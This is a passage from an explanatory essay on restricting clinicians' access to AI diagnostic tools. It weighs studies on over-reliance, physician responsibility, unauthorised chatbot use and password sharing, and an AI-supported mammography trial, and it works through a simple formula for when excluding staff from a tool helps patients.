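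The AMA's proposal could make over-reliance worse. A doctor who followed wrong advice would have a defence, since she had used the product as intended, but one who rejected correct advice might not, because the product had not caused the injury. Unless the law also protected reasonable disagreement, accepting the advice would become even safer legally for doctors.

### Responsibility on paper and a real check

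Hospitals that limit access often make named people responsible for the advice. This creates a check only if it makes those people examine the advice more carefully. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested the effect of responsibility on 96 licensed physicians. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw a diagnosis from ChatGPT (GPT-5.2), and could then revise their own if the two differed.

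Before starting, some physicians read that they bore full responsibility for the diagnosis. Their final accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 59.2% in a control group. Others read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. They were right in 49.6% of cases, which was not a statistically significant fall, but their confidence became a significantly worse predictor of whether they were right.

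Another group received reminders of their responsibility when their diagnosis differed from ChatGPT's. Their accuracy was 71.7%, about 10 percentage points higher than the control group's. If this result holds up, a hospital would do better to prompt people when they disagree with a tool than to just appoint a responsible reviewer.

The experiment had only 24 physicians in each group. Liu and Wu reported accuracy across all ten cases, so the prompts may have led physicians to accept more right advice, reject more wrong advice, or both. When a physician and ChatGPT agreed, the software moved directly to the next case, so physicians saw no prompt when they and ChatGPT made the same mistake. Liu and Wu also warn that alert fatigue might reduce the prompt's effect over time. The statement about full responsibility carried no real consequences, unlike the accountability in the laboratory experiment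 described earlier.

Limiting access could add a better check by keeping one person's judgement independent. If a reviewer and the treating doctor both see a wrong score, it can mislead both of them. If only the reviewer sees it, the doctor can examine the patient without its influence, and the reviewer can compare the doctor's opinion with the score. For this to work, the reviewer would have to ask for the doctor's opinion before mentioning the score. At Duke, the doctor knew from the telephone call itself that the software had raised an alert, so the doctor's judgement was no longer independent. No hospital in the research described here has tried asking for the doctor's opinion first.

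### Chatbots, borrowed passwords and messages from colleagues

A doctor who loses access to a hospital's diagnostic tool can open a public chatbot on her phone. In a December 2025 survey of 518 US health care professionals, including administrators, 40% had encountered unauthorised AI tools in their organisations and 17% had used one (Fierce Healthcare, *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*). Among doctors, 15% had used one, and one in ten of all respondents had done so for direct patient care. Users cited faster work and better functions, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The survey came from Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells AI tools to hospitals and benefits if they worry about unapproved ones, but people also tend to under-report breaking rules.

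A second survey, by the market research firm Black Book, found higher use. Of 136 front-line staff, 58% had used general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Copilot for work in the past month, and 39% used them at least weekly. But Becker's Hospital Review's *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare* lists letters, emails and patient education among the common tasks. A badly written email rarely harms a patient, so the survey is weak evidence of how often staff follow wrong clinical advice.

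*General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,005 GPs in Britain in January 2025. A quarter had used generative AI in clinical practice, up from a fifth a year earlier. Of those users, 27% had asked it for possible diagnoses and 24% for treatment options. Most of this use was not forbidden, since 91% of all respondents said their employer had not prohibited it.

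Only 35 GPs said that their employer had prohibited generative AI in the past year, and use was higher in this group than among GPs without a ban. This is weak evidence that bans fail or backfire, because the survey asked whether GPs had ever used these tools, so a doctor who stopped when the ban began would still count as a user. Employers may also have introduced bans because their doctors were using chatbots, and doctors who use them are more likely to know the rules. Researchers would need to follow the same doctors before and after a ban to measure its effect.

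*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) examines why doctors use chatbots their employers have not approved, based on written answers from 357 physicians who used AI at work. The researchers had not set out to study unauthorised use, but restarted their analysis when they noticed how many doctors mentioned it. Doctors typically used ChatGPT through personal accounts on their own devices, sometimes as a "second opinion" on rare cases or possible diagnoses. Some were making up for gaps in the official systems. The answers date from the winter of 2023–24, and the sample excluded doctors who did not use AI, so the study cannot show how common the practice is. Petersson and colleagues conclude that health care organisations should not rely on prohibition alone.

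Even modest switching could cancel the reduction in exposure. If half of the doctors who lose access turn to a chatbot that is wrong twice as often as the hospital's tool, the group will see as much wrong advice as before. The hospital will also have no record of what the chatbot recommended, so it cannot audit the errors.

Chatbots are a poor substitute for some tools. A sepsis score, for example, needs fresh data from the record system every few minutes or hours, and no nurse will type all of it into her phone for every patient. She would need a colleague's password, or a colleague willing to tell her the score, to get around the hospital's decision to hide it.

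Password sharing was once very common. *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records* (Hassidim, Korach and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of medical staff from 2014 and early 2015. According to Healthcare Dive, 73.6% of the nearly 300 respondents had received a colleague's password, including every resident and 57.5% of the nurses. The researchers recruited through Facebook and email, so people with experience of password sharing may have been more likely to answer. The figures are also more than ten years old, and many hospitals have since changed how staff log in.

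*Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (2021) suggests that staff still shared logins. Most of those interviewed denied doing so, but five members of the support team acknowledged that it happened, usually because staff lacked time or a free computer. One physician imagined a colleague saying "Just fix it, I'm busy" when asked about a drug by telephone.

That reply would defeat a rule that only doctors may act on a recommendation, because the record would show that a doctor approved something a nurse had decided. It would also mislead anyone auditing how doctors respond to the tool. A colleague who reads a score aloud leaves no record, and the listener gets the number without the reasons or warnings that the screen may show beside it. How often staff pass on hidden scores this way is unknown.

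Limits can still be useful. Most respondents in the Wolters Kluwer survey had not used an unauthorised tool, and a limit inside the record system is harder to avoid than a written policy. But if a hospital restricts a diagnostic tool, some doctors will probably look for another, and it may be safer to offer them an approved chatbot whose answers the hospital can monitor.

### When excluding a group helps

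Suppose staff respect the limit. Whether it helps patients then depends on how much the excluded group gained from right advice and how much it lost from wrong advice. Let w be the share of advice that is wrong, b the added chance of an error when it is wrong, and g the gain in accuracy when it is right. Excluding the group increases the number of correct decisions only if

w × b > (1 − w) × g

The left side is the harm avoided and the right side is the benefit lost. In the earlier example of 100 cases, w = 0.10, b = 0.30 and g = 0.15. Exclusion would avoid 3 errors but lose 13.5 correct decisions, a net loss of 10.5.

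If 30% of the advice is wrong, right advice adds 10.5 correct decisions per 100. Exclusion then helps if b exceeds 0.35, because wrong advice removes more than 10.5 correct decisions per 100. At the original b of 0.30, the group would still be slightly better off with the tool. In general, exclusion helps when w is greater than g ÷ (b + g), which is one-third at the original b.

A smaller gain from right advice lowers that threshold. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with access to a chatbot had a median diagnostic score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. If right advice improved accuracy by only three points and b stayed at 0.30, exclusion would help whenever more than about 9% of the advice was wrong. But the chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than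 the physicians without it, so the physicians with access had plenty of good advice to use. Training them to use it might have helped more than removing their access.

As in the aneurysm experiment, the people who over-rely most on advice may also gain the most from it. Suppose 10% of the advice is wrong, and inexperienced doctors have a b of 0.40 and a g of 0.25, while experienced doctors have a b of 0.10 and a g of 0.03. Inexperienced doctors then lose four correct decisions per 100 cases to wrong advice, and experienced doctors lose one. But the inexperienced doctors still have a net gain of 18.5 correct decisions per 100 cases, compared with 1.7 for the experienced doctors.

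The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but some do more harm than others. In the example with 10% wrong advice, exclusion would be justified if an error caused by the tool did more than 4.5 times as much harm as an error it prevented. This could be true of software that recommends irreversible surgery.

Sepsis alerts usually have the opposite imbalance. Suppose 85% of alerts are false, and a correct alert raises the chance of timely treatment by 30 percentage points. If late treatment does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary examination, withholding the alerts could not reduce overall harm, even if every false alert led to an unnecessary examination. Withholding them could help if nurses and doctors responded by giving antibiotics instead of examining the patient, or if false alerts took time from other patients.

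A limit that sends advice through reviewers loses less than outright exclusion. Suppose the reviewers' colleagues keep 80% of the benefit of right advice and suffer 30% of the harm from wrong advice. The table shows the change in correct decisions per 100 cases, compared with no tool, when b is 0.30 and g is 0.15.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Everyone sees the advice | Reviewers pass on what they believe | Nobody sees it |
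|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +10.5 | +9.9 | 0 |
| 30% | +1.5 | +5.7 | 0 |

Using reviewers gives slightly worse results than open access when the tool is good, and much better results when it is poor. The 80% and 30% figures are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out the reviewers' time. Still, the calculation suggests that a hospital should first find out how often the tool is wrong. If the tool is wrong often enough to need reviewers, improving or replacing it may be cheaper than using them.

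A Swedish trial of breast screening gives an idea of how much patients can lose when doctors work without a good tool. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Lund University explains that the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

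*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues), published in The Lancet in January 2026, reported that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. At those rates, screening with AI would find about 67 more cancers for every 1,000 women with breast cancer. Epocrates notes that specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI did not increase the rate of false alarms.

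If a screening programme did not use the software on half of its mammograms, and the software helped equally with all of them, the programme would miss about 34 of those 67 cancers at screening. Radiologists in the trial may well have followed some wrong advice, and Gommers and colleagues did not measure this separately. But the detection figures already include any harm this caused, and the AI group still found more cancers.

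The trial tested an entire workflow, including the use of one reader or two, so it cannot show how much any individual radiologist gained from seeing the marks. Some radiologists might have done as well without them.
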